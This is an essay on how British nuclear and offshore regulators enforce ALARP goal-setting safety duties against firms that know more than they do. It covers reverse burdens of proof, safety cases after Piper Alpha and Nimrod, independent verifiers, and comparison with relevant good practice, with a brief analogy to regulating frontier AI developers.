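# Enforcing goal-setting safety duties against firms that know more than their regulator

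## The duty, the regulators and what firms know that regulators do not

A goal-setting safety duty is a legal duty that states a result, usually that a firm must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and leaves the firm to choose the means. Such duties have been central to British workplace safety law since 1974, and they cover some of the country's most hazardous activities, including nuclear power stations and North Sea oil platforms. A state regulator has to decide whether the duty holder, the firm or person bound by the duty, has done enough. The duty holder designed the plant, runs it and pays for it, so it usually knows more than the regulator about what could go wrong, what further precautions it could take and what they would cost. Economists call this gap an information asymmetry. British nuclear and offshore regulators have worked with one for decades, and a state body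 that tried to hold frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) to a similar duty would face one too.

### The duty and its meaning

Two provisions of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* do most of the work. Section 2(1) covers employees: every employer must ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable, the health, safety and welfare at work" of the people it employs. Section 3(1) covers everybody else whom the business may affect. The employer must "conduct his undertaking in such a way as to ensure", with the same qualification, that these people "are not thereby exposed to risks to their health or safety". A family living next to a reactor depends on section 3. (The guide for inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, places this duty in section 2(2). That is a slip. Section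 2(2) only spells out what the duty to employees includes, such as safe plant and proper training.)

A duty holder can breach section 3 without an accident. The Court of Appeal held in 1993, in a case against the Science Museum, that "risk" in that section means the possibility of danger, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) reminds its staff of this. A regulator can therefore act before anyone is hurt, but it must then argue about events that have not happened, and the duty holder's better knowledge matters most in those arguments.

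Lawyers shorten "so far as is reasonably practicable" to SFAIRP. Engineers and inspectors mostly say ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", and HSE applies the same tests to both. The meaning comes from a case older than the Act, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Part of the side of an underground road had fallen on a colliery timberman and killed him. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, unless the owner could prove that this was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that the wall had looked firm, that its flaw was hidden, and that if it had to support this road it would have to support every road in every mine. The Court of Appeal ruled against the Board and did not accept that a duty to support this road meant a duty to support them all. More than half of the existing roads already had artificial support,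 according to CASCAIDr's case summary, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), and the Board's officials had never considered whether this one should have it.

Lord Justice Asquith described the exercise that the officials had skipped, in which the owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner may decline the measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and the risk is insignificant by comparison. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost weighs less as the risk grows.

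Under ALARP, a duty holder may therefore have to adopt a measure that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject for costing more than it is worth. The introduction for new staff in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two easy cases: spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, and spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. Real disputes fall between these cases, and HSE has no formula for deciding when a cost is grossly disproportionate.

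Even judges can overlook that the test is weighted towards safety. *Walsh v CP Hart & Sons Ltd*, a note by barristers at Parklane Plowden, describes a 2020 High Court appeal over a worker's fall of about a metre from the back of a delivery vehicle whose tail lift was down. The trial judge asked only whether it would have been proportionate to keep the lift raised while someone was inside, and found for the employer, although the employer had adopted that measure after the accident. Mr Justice Martin Spencer reversed the decision. He held that the test was not a "mere balancing act" and that the employer had to show that the cost and difficulty of the measure substantially outweighed the risk.

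In enforcing the duty, neither ONR nor HSE considers whether a particular duty holder can afford a measure. However, ALARP does not require zero risk or every conceivable safeguard. HSE tells its staff to expect that harm will sometimes occur even where the duty holder has done all the law requires, so an accident alone does not show that the firm broke the law.

### Goals and fixed rules

The alternative is a prescriptive duty, which fixes the standard or the method in advance. ONR's example is a numerical limit on radiation dose. An inspector can check compliance by comparing a worker's recorded dose with the limit.

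Suppose that workers at a plant receive half the permitted dose. The plant complies with the limit, but it may still breach the goal-setting duty in the Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017, which requires the employer to restrict exposure so far as is reasonably practicable. A cheap shield or a shorter task might halve the dose again. The dose records do not show whether such measures are reasonably practicable. The inspector has to find out which shields would fit, whether they would get in the way of other safety work, and what they would cost, and the people who know are the plant's own employees.

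HSE accepts this in return for flexibility. Firms can choose the method that suits them and adopt new ones without waiting for the law to change, but both they and the inspector have to exercise judgement. This is seldom hard for everyday hazards, because they are usually covered by relevant good practice (the controls that a regulator accepts as normally enough in similar circumstances). Judgement is harder for complex or novel activities with severe consequences, where nobody has yet established such a practice.

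### The regulators

ONR regulates safety at nuclear sites in Great Britain. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, certain installations need a site licence, to which ONR attaches conditions. Condition 23 requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that its activity is safe enough. ONR expects the safety case to demonstrate that risks are ALARP. HSE and local authorities enforce workplace safety law more generally, and HSE's remit includes major-accident hazards on offshore oil and gas installations. The courts have the final say over both regulators on what was reasonably practicable.

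The nuclear half of this system is being reformed. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, published its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* in November 2025. The review made 47 recommendations and called for a "radical reset", according to World Nuclear News's *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations*. In *Building our nuclear nation*, published in March 2026, the government accepted the finding that regulation had become fragmented, overly cautious and too slow. It accepted all 47 recommendations "in principle", according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, and promised to implement them by the end of 2027.

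### Piper Alpha and the move to safety cases

Goal-setting came later to the offshore industry, after a disaster. On 6 July 1988 a release of hydrocarbons led to explosions and fires on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform operated by Occidental Petroleum, and 167 people died. The Department of Energy responded in 1989 with a traditional rule requiring emergency shutdown valves on pipelines. Lord Cullen, whom the government had appointed to hold a public inquiry, took a different approach in his report, published on 12 November 1990. It made 106 recommendations, and Barrell (1992) records that the government immediately accepted them all. The first, quoted in Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was that the operator of each installation should be required to submit a safety case to the regulator. Another put offshore safety under a single body within HSE.

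Part of the argument for the change was that fixed rules cover only dangers their drafters already understand, and an operator can obey them all without asking how the parts of its own platform might fail together. Mansfield (1992) explained the new rules as a way to get measures that fit their purpose and keep improving with technology and experience, with the onus on operators to demonstrate safety. Allison (1995), who had become head of HSE's Offshore Safety Division the year before, called the change a "radical shift". Officials no longer had to know the right safety measures in advance, but they had to be able to judge whether the measures an operator proposed were good ones.

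The first Safety Case Regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, and after 30 November 1995 no one could lawfully operate an installation without a safety case that HSE had accepted. The industry supported the change. Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations* reported that its trade association had itself proposed a single regulator and formal safety assessments to the inquiry. Charles Woolfson, a critic of the regime, attributed this support to self-interest, arguing in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered* that companies dismissed any rule with specific targets as "old-fashioned" and used the language of goal-setting to keep a high degree of discretion for themselves.

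Woolfson has a point, but perhaps overstates it. In interviews for HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), managers' most common worry about the new regime was a drift back to prescription. But they also credited safety cases with a more systematic approach to risk, as Cullen had hoped, and a firm may dislike detailed rules for good reasons as well as bad. The basis for HSE's finding that risk had fallen substantially is more telling. The evidence included quantified risk data from a limited number of the safety cases HSE had assessed, so the regulator judged the success of its regime partly with figures that came from the duty holders.

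### Four advantages a firm may hold

That dependence has several parts, and they are worth separating because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The most obvious is knowledge of the hazard. ONR warns its inspectors that a nuclear site may present hazards that are "possibly unique to a particular installation". No other operator has experience of such a hazard, and there is no accident record from elsewhere. The licensee holds the drawings and the maintenance history, and employs the people who know how the plant behaves. But a firm can have this information without understanding the hazard. The Coal Board had every opportunity to think about its roadway and never did. The 1995 evaluation found that some offshore companies handed the quantified risk assessment in their safety cases to outside contractors, mainly because they lacked the expertise or resources to do it themselves.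 A regulator with good analysts could well have understood some of those calculations better than the firm that submitted them.

A firm's knowledge of alternative measures is harder for the regulator to offset. When an operator submits a safety case for an installation still at the design stage, HSE assesses only the chosen design. The operator's engineers may have rejected several other layouts, for reasons of safety or cost, that HSE does not see. HSE can draw on what it knows of good practice and other possible designs, and it can reject the case or ask the operator to consider something else. But it is poorly placed to press for an option that none of its staff has thought of.

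Regulators also depend on firms to learn what safety measures truly cost. HSE counts installation, operation, maintenance, temporary shutdown and lost productivity as part of the sacrifice, less any gains that the measure brings the firm. Nearly all of those figures come from the firm's own accounts. HSE faced the same problem on a larger scale when it assessed the cost of the offshore regime. Its economists had forecast between £1.2 billion and £2 billion. The 1995 evaluation estimated the cost to the end of that year at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion, which was possible only because researchers from Aberdeen University had surveyed a sample of 21 companies. The survey had to separate spending on safety cases from what the same companies had spent for other reasons after Piper Alpha, which an outsider could hardly have done alone. None of this suggests that the companies inflated their figures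 (the estimate was at the low end of the forecast), but a regulator that must ask a firm what a measure costs has little evidence against which to check the answer.

The firms' last advantage is that they have more money and time for a dispute, and better information would not remove it. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reported that operators and owners had submitted 215 safety cases for existing installations and designs, all but one of them on time. The Offshore Safety Division had to work through all of them before the end of November 1995, while each company had only its own cases to defend. Woolfson accuses the industry of having in effect vetoed successive tranches of regulation in negotiations with the regulator. His account is partisan and concerns the drafting of rules rather than a contested decision about one platform, but in both settings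 the industry has the money and time to keep arguing for longer than the regulator.

### The regulator's tasks in order

A regulator that doubts a duty holder's claim to have done enough needs expert staff, money and independence for each step it must then take.

1. It obtains the evidence, which means the safety case, the data behind it and the options that the firm considered and dropped.
2. It compares the firm's measures with relevant good practice, if any exists for the activity.
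3. If the firm argues that a further measure would cost too much, it tests the figures for both risk and cost.
4. Where the law makes the activity depend on its agreement, it withholds that agreement until the evidence satisfies it.
5. It inspects the site to see whether the firm does what the safety case describes, and issues a notice if the firm falls short.
6. It defends the decision before a tribunal or court, possibly against a firm with more lawyers and more expert witnesses than it can muster.

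## Making the duty holder produce the evidence

To close the information gap through its own investigations, a regulator would need about as many engineers as the industry it regulates. British law mostly makes the firm do the explaining instead. It goes furthest in the criminal courts, where a firm that has exposed people to a risk must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

### The burden of proof in a prosecution

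Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* applies when a firm stands trial for failing to do something so far as is reasonably practicable. Once the prosecution has proved its part of the case, "it shall be for the accused to prove" that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Lawyers call this a reverse burden, because the prosecution normally has to prove every element of a crime. HSE's *Proving the offence* explains that the firm has to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, the standard for civil claims, rather than beyond reasonable doubt. The firm still loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

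In February 1975 an MP asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. Harold Walker, answering for the Department of Employment, refused, saying that defendants would already have considered what was practicable because their statutory duty required it (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W*, 1975). On this view, a firm that has done its job can produce the answer from its records, unlike a firm in the Coal Board's position, whose officials never considered the question.

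It was less obvious whether such a rule is fair to defendants. Crown Court judges had reached conflicting decisions, according to the law firm CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*. A judge quoted in CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions* saw no "pressing social need" to reverse the normal rules. The alternative was an evidential burden, under which the firm would only have to raise some evidence for its defence, and the prosecution would then have to disprove that defence beyond reasonable doubt.

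The Court of Appeal chose the heavier burden in *Davies v HSE* (2002). Mr Davies ran a plant hire firm, and a reversing JCB had crushed one of his self-employed subcontractors to death. The judges accepted that under section 40 a jury might convict a man while still unsure whether he could have done more, and that the state had to justify this. They held that the nature of the regime justified it, for reasons the Court of Appeal later summarised in *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021). People who choose to run a business in a regulated field accept its controls. The prosecution still has to prove that the defendant owed a duty and exposed someone to risk, and the defendant knows the facts needed for the defence. In complicated cases, which may be the most serious, the defendant may hold the only relevant expertise. The judges also feared that a lighter burden would make the trial about what the regulator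 thought should have happened, when Parliament had wanted the court to look at what the defendant did.

The 2021 appeal contains the best case against this reasoning. A nursing home resident had died after scalding water entered her bath, and the company's barrister argued that the courts should reconsider *Davies*. He said that inspectors had ample powers to investigate, that experts for both sides gave evidence in virtually every such trial, and that juries could now draw conclusions from a defendant's silence. The director's barrister pointed out that individuals had not faced prison when the court decided *Davies* but now faced up to two years. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal, mainly because the House of Lords had since approved *Davies*, so it did not have to answer the practical points in detail. Those points have some force for a nursing home, where an independent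 engineer can say which valve the bath needed, but less for a reactor whose designers may be the only people who fully understand it.

The House of Lords gave that approval in *R v Chargot* (2008), which also settled how much the prosecution must prove before the burden shifts. Horlock and Snarr's *Proving it in reverse* recounts that Shaun Riley, an employee of Chargot Limited, was fatally injured while driving a dumper truck in January 2003. No one witnessed the accident, and Solicitors Journal's *Sweet tangerine* (2011) notes that how it happened remained unknown. The defendants argued that the prosecution had to identify and prove the particular acts or omissions that broke the law. Lord Hope disagreed, because sections 2 and 3 prescribe a result. The prosecution has to prove only that the employer did not achieve that result, and the employer must then prove its defence under section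 40.

The prosecution's threshold at this first stage is low. In *EGS Ltd, R. v* (2009), a nine-year-old boy leaned through a 160-millimetre gap beside an electric gate and pressed the exit button on the inside of the pillar. The gate opened and crushed him. The trial judge stopped the main charge against the firm that had installed the electrical components, partly because he thought the risk had not been foreseeable, and noted that no guidance covered the position of such buttons. The Court of Appeal reversed his ruling. The prosecution had to prove a risk that was more than trivial or fanciful, but not that the firm should have foreseen it or that the firm caused the death. A firm working with a new technology therefore cannot stop a prosecution at this stage by pointing out that no standard exists.

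*Chargot* helps a regulator least before an accident. Where someone has been hurt at work, Lord Hope said, the facts will usually speak for themselves. Where nobody has, the prosecution must identify the particular risk and prove how the employer breached its duty, and the evidence for that may be in the employer's files. Nuclear and offshore regulators want to act at this stage, before anyone is hurt. Even after an accident, HSE advises its prosecutors to bring evidence of what the defendant could reasonably have done, a practice known as advance rebuttal, because they may not be able to do so after closing their case. When sentencing, the court may also consider how far the firm fell short. Section 40 determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, but the regulator still has to find its own experts.

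### Decisions outside the criminal courts

Section 40 covers only "proceedings for an offence", and most of a regulator's work never reaches a criminal court. If a firm appeals against an inspector's enforcement notice, the case goes to an employment tribunal. In the tribunal case *TMF Dordon Ltd v Mr A Nayar*, the burden was on the inspector to show the alleged breaches. This fits the usual order of proceedings, in which the inspector who served the notice gives evidence before the firm does, according to HSE's *Employment tribunal hearings*.

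The reverse burden also does not apply to duties that lack the qualifier "reasonably practicable". ONR's *Fundamental Principles of safety assessment* (2023) notes that various nuclear licence conditions impose an absolute duty to make and implement adequate arrangements. A licensee charged with breaching one of these conditions cannot use cost as a defence. The prosecution has to prove that the arrangements were inadequate or that the licensee did not follow them, which is often easier than arguing about what was practicable.

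No one is on trial when a regulator decides whether to accept a safety case, so the regulator relies on its own policy and its power to refuse. HSE presumes that the duty holder should adopt a risk reduction measure unless it can show gross disproportion. Under HSE's guidance for major-hazard inspectors, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, duty holders likewise demonstrate that they have the necessary measures in place, and inspectors assess the demonstration.

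Under the same guidance, risks count as ALARP if neither the inspectors nor the operator can identify a further measure that looks reasonable at first sight. This rule favours the firm, since an operator that has not looked very hard for measures may benefit unless the inspectors think of some themselves. HSE does require duty holders to consider all risk reduction options when good practice is not enough, and it insists on face-to-face discussion whenever an accident could harm many people at once. But if nobody wrote an option down, inspectors have no record of it to follow up.

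### What a safety case must contain

Nuclear Licence Condition 23 requires a safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The safety case must identify the limits and conditions needed to keep that operation safe, which the condition calls operating rules, and the licensee must keep to them. Condition 14 requires the licensee to have proper arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, from design through to decommissioning.

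Operating rules give the inspector specific requirements to check. If the safety argument for a reactor depends on coolant staying below a certain temperature, that limit can become an operating rule, and the inspector can check the plant's logs against it. The licensee has in effect written a prescriptive rule for itself, using knowledge that ONR lacked.

What counts as adequate is largely a matter for ONR's guidance, which expects three kinds of analysis.

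- **Design basis analysis** takes the faults that a plant ought to withstand and tests whether its protection copes with them.
- **Probabilistic safety analysis** estimates how often combinations of failures would lead to harm.
- **Severe accident analysis** supposes that the protection has failed and works out what would happen next.

For a complex or high-hazard plant, ONR warns that the first may not be enough on its own. Meeting numerical risk targets is not enough either, and inspectors should look very carefully at any cost-benefit argument for departing from established good practice. The licensee must also be an "intelligent customer", able to understand the work others do for its safety case. A firm that buys a risk assessment from a contractor and cannot explain it would fail that test, as some of the offshore companies in HSE's 1995 evaluation might have.

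The offshore rules are more detailed. Under the Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015, the duty holder must demonstrate that its management system is adequate to comply with the law, that it can manage its contractors, and that it has arrangements for audit. It must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks, and taken or planned measures to control them. Under the schedules, it must also give particulars of the installation, including its layout, the number of people on board and how they would shelter and escape. The duty holder must then follow the procedures it has described, and must review the whole safety case at least every five years.

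An inspector can check most of this list against documents or the equipment itself. The firm's claim to have identified every major hazard is harder to check, because an inspector who knows less than the firm is unlikely to notice what it left out.

### Checkers whom the firm appoints

The law partly offsets this by making firms pay for a second opinion. Offshore, the duty holder must list its safety-critical elements, which are items whose failure could cause a major accident or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one, such as emergency shutdown valves and fire pumps. Independent and competent people, called verifiers, examine these items under a written scheme. They also comment on the list, and the duty holder must record any reservations they have about it. The duty holder chooses the verifiers. They need not come from another company, but they may not check their own work and must be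 far enough from the managers responsible to be objective. HSE sees a description of the scheme in the safety case, and inspectors can ask for the records.

Wells have a separate arrangement, under which the well operator appoints an examiner to review the well's design and condition from planning to final abandonment. Before work on a well begins, the operator must notify HSE and state that it has considered the examiner's findings and regards its risk controls as suitable. HSE therefore knows before drilling starts that someone outside the design team has looked at the well, but it still depends largely on the operator's account of the examiner's conclusions.

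Licence Condition 13 requires nuclear licensees to have a nuclear safety committee. The licensee appoints the members, at least one of whom must be independent of its operations, and ONR approves the terms of reference. The committee only advises, but the licensee must send ONR a full record of each meeting and, if it intends to reject the committee's advice, must tell ONR why. This last requirement is probably the most useful to a regulator of any in this group, because a licensee cannot overrule its own advisers without ONR knowing.

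Many nuclear firms also have an internal independent oversight team, which assesses safety from outside the line of managers who run the plant. The industry guide, the Safety Directors Forum's *Independent Oversight* (2024), recommends that the team's mandate include authority to "go anywhere, look at anything", with any exclusions noted, and a route for raising concerns outside its own management chain. The firm sets the mandate and employs the team, whose main purpose is to give assurance to directors rather than to ONR, though ONR can ask to see its reports. The Forum stresses that its guidance is neither mandatory nor a minimum standard, so the team's strength depends a good deal on the board's willingness to hear bad news.

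All these checkers depend on the firm for fees, salaries or reappointment. That is a real weakness, but I would not call the checks worthless, because a verifier may spend weeks with equipment that an inspector sees for an hour. The regulator gains most when it receives the checker's disagreements in writing.

### Evidence the firm does not volunteer

Inspectors can obtain evidence beyond what a firm sends them. Section 20 of the 1974 Act lets them enter premises, take measurements and samples, demand documents and require people to answer questions. A prosecutor cannot use those answers against the person who gave them, and legally privileged documents are exempt. HSE can also demand information by formal notice, with ministerial consent, and ONR has similar powers under the Energy Act 2013.

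A firm that keeps inspectors out may damage its own case. The Employment Tribunal's *G D Precision Engineering Ltd v Richenda Jane Dixon* (2021) concerned guards on three milling machines at a small engineering company. When two inspectors and a police officer arrived in September 2018, the managing director refused them entry and showed them videos of the machines on his phone. He later appealed against the notice that followed. The tribunal accepted that he was a vastly experienced operator, and that HSE's specialist was not and had never seen the machines working. But it held that this omission "lies at the Appellant's door", and it upheld the notice with a modification. Machine guards are a familiar subject, so the specialist could form a view from outside. The ruling would have been less useful to an inspector who did not know what to look for.

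Cary Coglianese, Richard Zeckhauser and Edward Parson examined this difficulty in *Seeking Truth for Power* (2004). Their subject was rulemaking, but much of their analysis also applies to a dispute about one plant. Firms have reason to withhold what they know if they expect sharing it to bring stricter demands. The regulator can do its own research or ask outsiders, but both are slow and may miss what only the firms know. It can also compel disclosure, which works best when the regulator can specify exactly what it wants. Otherwise it has to give firms a reason to volunteer the information.

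One such reason is that firms' interests differ. An industry may gain from silence about a cheap safety measure, while a company that already uses it may gain from telling the regulator, since its rivals would have to adopt it too. Regular informal contact also helps, because people who expect to deal with each other again have more to lose by misleading one another. The danger is that the regulator grows too close to the industry. British policy leans towards more contact. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* suggests that more open discussion between the nuclear industry and its regulators could achieve regulatory outcomes more proportionately.

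Interests also differ inside a firm. The 1974 Act provides for trade unions to appoint safety representatives, whom the employer must consult, and for safety committees where the representatives ask for them. Offshore workers elect their representatives under separate regulations made in 1989, after Piper Alpha, and the duty holder must consult these representatives when it prepares or revises a safety case. The representatives may know that the night shift does a job differently from the procedure in the safety case.

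A worker who would rather go straight to the regulator has some protection under the Employment Rights Act 1996, which makes it unlawful to dismiss or mistreat a worker for making a protected disclosure. Protected disclosures include reports that someone's health or safety is in danger, if the worker reasonably believes that making the report is in the public interest. Workers can make such reports to HSE or ONR, and a confidentiality agreement cannot prevent them from doing so. ONR's *Regulatory guidance* lists a process for handling disclosures and a guide to making one. The protection is mostly the right to bring a claim before an employment tribunal after the employer has retaliated, which may be little comfort to a specialist in an industry with only a few employers.

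### Nimrod and the search for confirming evidence

Section 40 and the safety case both give firms good reason to produce evidence in their own favour, but little reason to look for evidence against themselves. The main criticism of safety cases starts from this imbalance.

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have averted the loss. The fire most probably started when escaped fuel reached a very hot air duct, a danger built into the design decades earlier. The people preparing the safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully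 for 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without doing its job properly.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it is not. She said safety engineers should instead try to show how the system could cause an accident. She also complained that advocates of safety cases had produced little empirical evidence that the method works. If she is right about the bias, a duty to demonstrate safety may encourage firms to discount evidence of danger.

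Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change them. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand, with more of the work done by people who know the equipment. A safety case can also include a good hazard analysis, and ONR requires licensees to analyse severe accidents, which means supposing that their protection has failed. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, goes further and asks authors to record and answer "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false. This makes bias easier to spot, although an author can still choose defeaters that are easy to answer.

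A better reply for defenders of the civil regimes is that the Ministry of Defence both operated the Nimrod and regulated its airworthiness. The government set up a separate Military Aviation Authority only after the review. ONR and HSE, by contrast, do not run the plants they regulate, and they can refuse a case that does not persuade them. That is a safeguard only if their staff can find the weaknesses in an argument written to persuade them. The managers' praise for safety cases in HSE's 1995 evaluation does not settle the matter either, since those managers had written or commissioned them.

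In practice, regulators should ask for the material a firm would leave out of a sales pitch: the options its engineers rejected, the reservations its verifiers recorded, and the advice it declined to follow.

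## Comparing the claim with relevant good practice

Once it has the firm's evidence, a regulator usually starts by asking what controls competent firms already use against the same hazard. This is easier than working out from first principles what more the firm might do, which would require studying the plant as closely as its designers did. If the accepted standard for a pressure vessel calls for two relief valves and the firm has fitted one, an inspector can notice the difference without special knowledge of the plant, and the firm has to explain why its vessel is unusual.

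The comparison works because somebody has already weighed the risk against the cost. Under its *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), HSE recognises a practice as good only if satisfied that it takes account of the risks, the sacrifice and benefits, and the technical feasibility of the controls. HSE can take months over that judgement, consult several firms, and then use the result in every similar case. Familiar methods of analysis also save effort. The Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* points out that a standardised approach spares the regulator from learning a bespoke method before assessing the result.

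### What makes a practice relevant and good

ONR tells its inspectors to pay attention to each word in "relevant good practice". A practice can be a piece of equipment, a maintenance schedule or a training programme. It can also be a way of analysing risk, so an inspector may object to an unusual calculation even when the equipment is ordinary.

In "relevant good practice", "good" means good enough to reduce the risk to ALARP. Best practice, the highest standard that anyone achieves, goes beyond what the law requires, and ONR does not normally consider it. HSE suggests that designers of new plant compare their work with the safety levels of "best practice" designs, but only as a guide. An inspector therefore cannot prove a breach just by finding one firm with a better control, though the finding helps if the firm in dispute has claimed that such a control is technically impossible.

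Most of the argument is likely to be about whether a practice is relevant. It has to fit the hazard, the legal duty and any constraints from other laws. The age of the plant also matters. HSE expects new plant to meet current good practice as a starting point, whereas the operator of an existing plant must compare it with the current standard and make whatever upgrades are reasonably practicable. The operator may be able to adopt part of a modern standard when adopting all of it would be impracticable.

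The most relevant comparison is with an identical plant. When a company builds the same reactor design several times, ONR may let it use the previous plant as a template for the next, generally without reopening the old ALARP arguments. The overall nuclear risk must be low and the time between the plants reasonable. The company must also take account of what it has learned since the previous plant and of differences between the sites. ONR has written a strategy for applying this approach at Sizewell C, the nuclear power station under construction in Suffolk.

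### The sources and their weight

ONR ranks the sources of good practice by their significance and the weight that a court would probably give them.

1. Approved Codes of Practice come first, because they have a special legal status. If the prosecution proves that a defendant did not follow the relevant part of a code, the court will find the defendant at fault unless it can show that it complied with the law in some other way. A firm that follows the code has done enough on the matters the code covers.
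2. Next is guidance that regulators publish, including HSE's guidance and ONR's own guides to inspection and technical assessment.
3. Other written sources include guidance from government departments, industry bodies and professional institutes, and standards from organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).
4. Unwritten practice comes last. HSE will recognise it only if an industry has clearly defined and established it. The artificial supports in more than half of the Coal Board's roads, in the *Edwards* case, might be an example.

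A less authoritative source is sometimes more useful. A code for all employers who work with radiation probably contains little about one component of one reactor, while an engineering standard lower down the list may cover it exactly. A firm might also be tempted to pick the easiest requirement from each of several standards. ONR discourages mixing standards if a single one covers the whole subject, but allows it if the overall result still meets the duty.

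### Departing from good practice

Relevant good practice is a concept of regulatory policy, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) acknowledges that the concept has no legal basis of its own. The regulator's view of what counts as good practice is likely to persuade a court, but a firm may choose another approach if it still reduces the risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). If a dispute reached court, the judgment would in effect define good practice for those circumstances.

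In practice the regulators ask for a little more than this suggests. HSE does not normally accept less protection than current good practice would provide, and a firm that wants to do something different must satisfy HSE that the risks will be no greater. ONR's policy is much the same, and it does not let a firm reject good practice on the strength of a cost-benefit analysis alone. But the statute does not require a measure if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A firm could therefore propose something much cheaper and slightly less safe, fail to persuade the regulator, and then win in court. The word "normally" in HSE's policy allows HSE to concede such a case before it reaches court.

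An example shows what proving equivalence involves. Suppose a standard calls for a pipe carrying a toxic liquid to have two automatic shut-off valves, one after the other, and for staff to test both every year. An operator says its older plant has room for only one valve and offers to test that valve every month.

This comparison assumes that a valve of this type develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average. With yearly tests, a fault goes unnoticed for about six months, so a single valve would be out of action roughly 1 per cent of the time. Two valves that failed independently would both be out of action only about 0.01 per cent of the time, but valves from the same batch, maintained by the same technician, sometimes fail for the same reason. If one fault in ten disables both valves, the standard arrangement is out of action about 0.11 per cent of the time. The operator's single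 valve, tested monthly, is out of action about 0.08 per cent of the time, so on these figures the proposal is slightly safer than the standard.

The result reverses if only one fault in 50 disables both valves, which might be the case if they came from different manufacturers. The standard arrangement is then out of action about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the operator's proposal is out of action for more than twice as long.

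The inspector can choose between these answers without understanding the whole plant, because the dispute has narrowed to how often such valves fail together, whether staff will test the valve every month, and whether a second one really will not fit. HSE prefers physical controls to procedures, and a monthly test is a procedure that busy people can skip, so an inspector might ask the operator to automate it. ONR also expects firms to consider partial or alternative measures when the full one is impracticable, so the operator should be ready to say whether it could fit the second valve at the next major overhaul.

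The operator still knows more than the inspector about each of these points. But the inspector now knows what to ask for.

### The Safety Assessment Principles

The main guidance for nuclear plants is ONR's Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs). Inspectors use them to judge safety cases, from a plant's siting to its decommissioning. One principle, defence in depth, calls for several independent barriers, so that if one fails another can still prevent or limit a release of radioactive material. ONR regards the SAPs as relevant good practice, together with the standards of the IAEA and the Western European Nuclear Regulators Association. But it intends the SAPs as guidance for inspectors, not as design or operational standards.

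The SAPs also contain nine numerical targets for radiation doses and accident risks, each with a Basic Safety Level and a much lower Basic Safety Objective. ONR considers risks above the Level unacceptable and risks below the Objective "broadly acceptable", meaning comparable with the ordinary risks of daily life.

ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft of the next edition, gives an upper value of 1 in 10,000 a year and a lower value of 1 in a million a year for an individual's risk of dying in a radiation accident. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the upper value is 1 in 100,000 a year and the lower is 1 in 10 million.

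A licensee might put the accident risk to its nearest neighbour at 1 in 200,000 a year. That lies between the two values, so ONR would take an interest, but the figure doesn't show whether the licensee could cheaply add another barrier. If it could, it may be in breach of its duty even though the risk is well below the upper value. The licensee of a plant above the upper value may already have done everything reasonably practicable. ONR would then want a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible, and might consider whether the plant should operate at all.

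The legal duty also continues below the lower value, but ONR puts little effort into the plant there and does not usually ask for further improvements. The firm's estimate therefore strongly affects how closely ONR looks. If the licensee revises its figure from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 2 million, perhaps by assuming that one component is more reliable, the plant moves into the region where inspectors would normally leave it alone. In the draft, ONR makes this restraint conditional on a credible estimate. To test that, ONR needs people who can examine the licensee's calculation in detail, and comparison with good practice was supposed to reduce the need for them.

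### When an industry writes its own standard

HSE's possible sources of good practice include guidance agreed by trade federations, and unwritten good practice is what the industry already does. If every firm in an industry neglects a precaution, the firms could therefore present the neglect as normal practice. This could have happened in *Edwards*. By 1949 the Coal Board owned nearly all of Britain's mines, and if it had supported none of its roads, there would have been no better British practice to compare it with.

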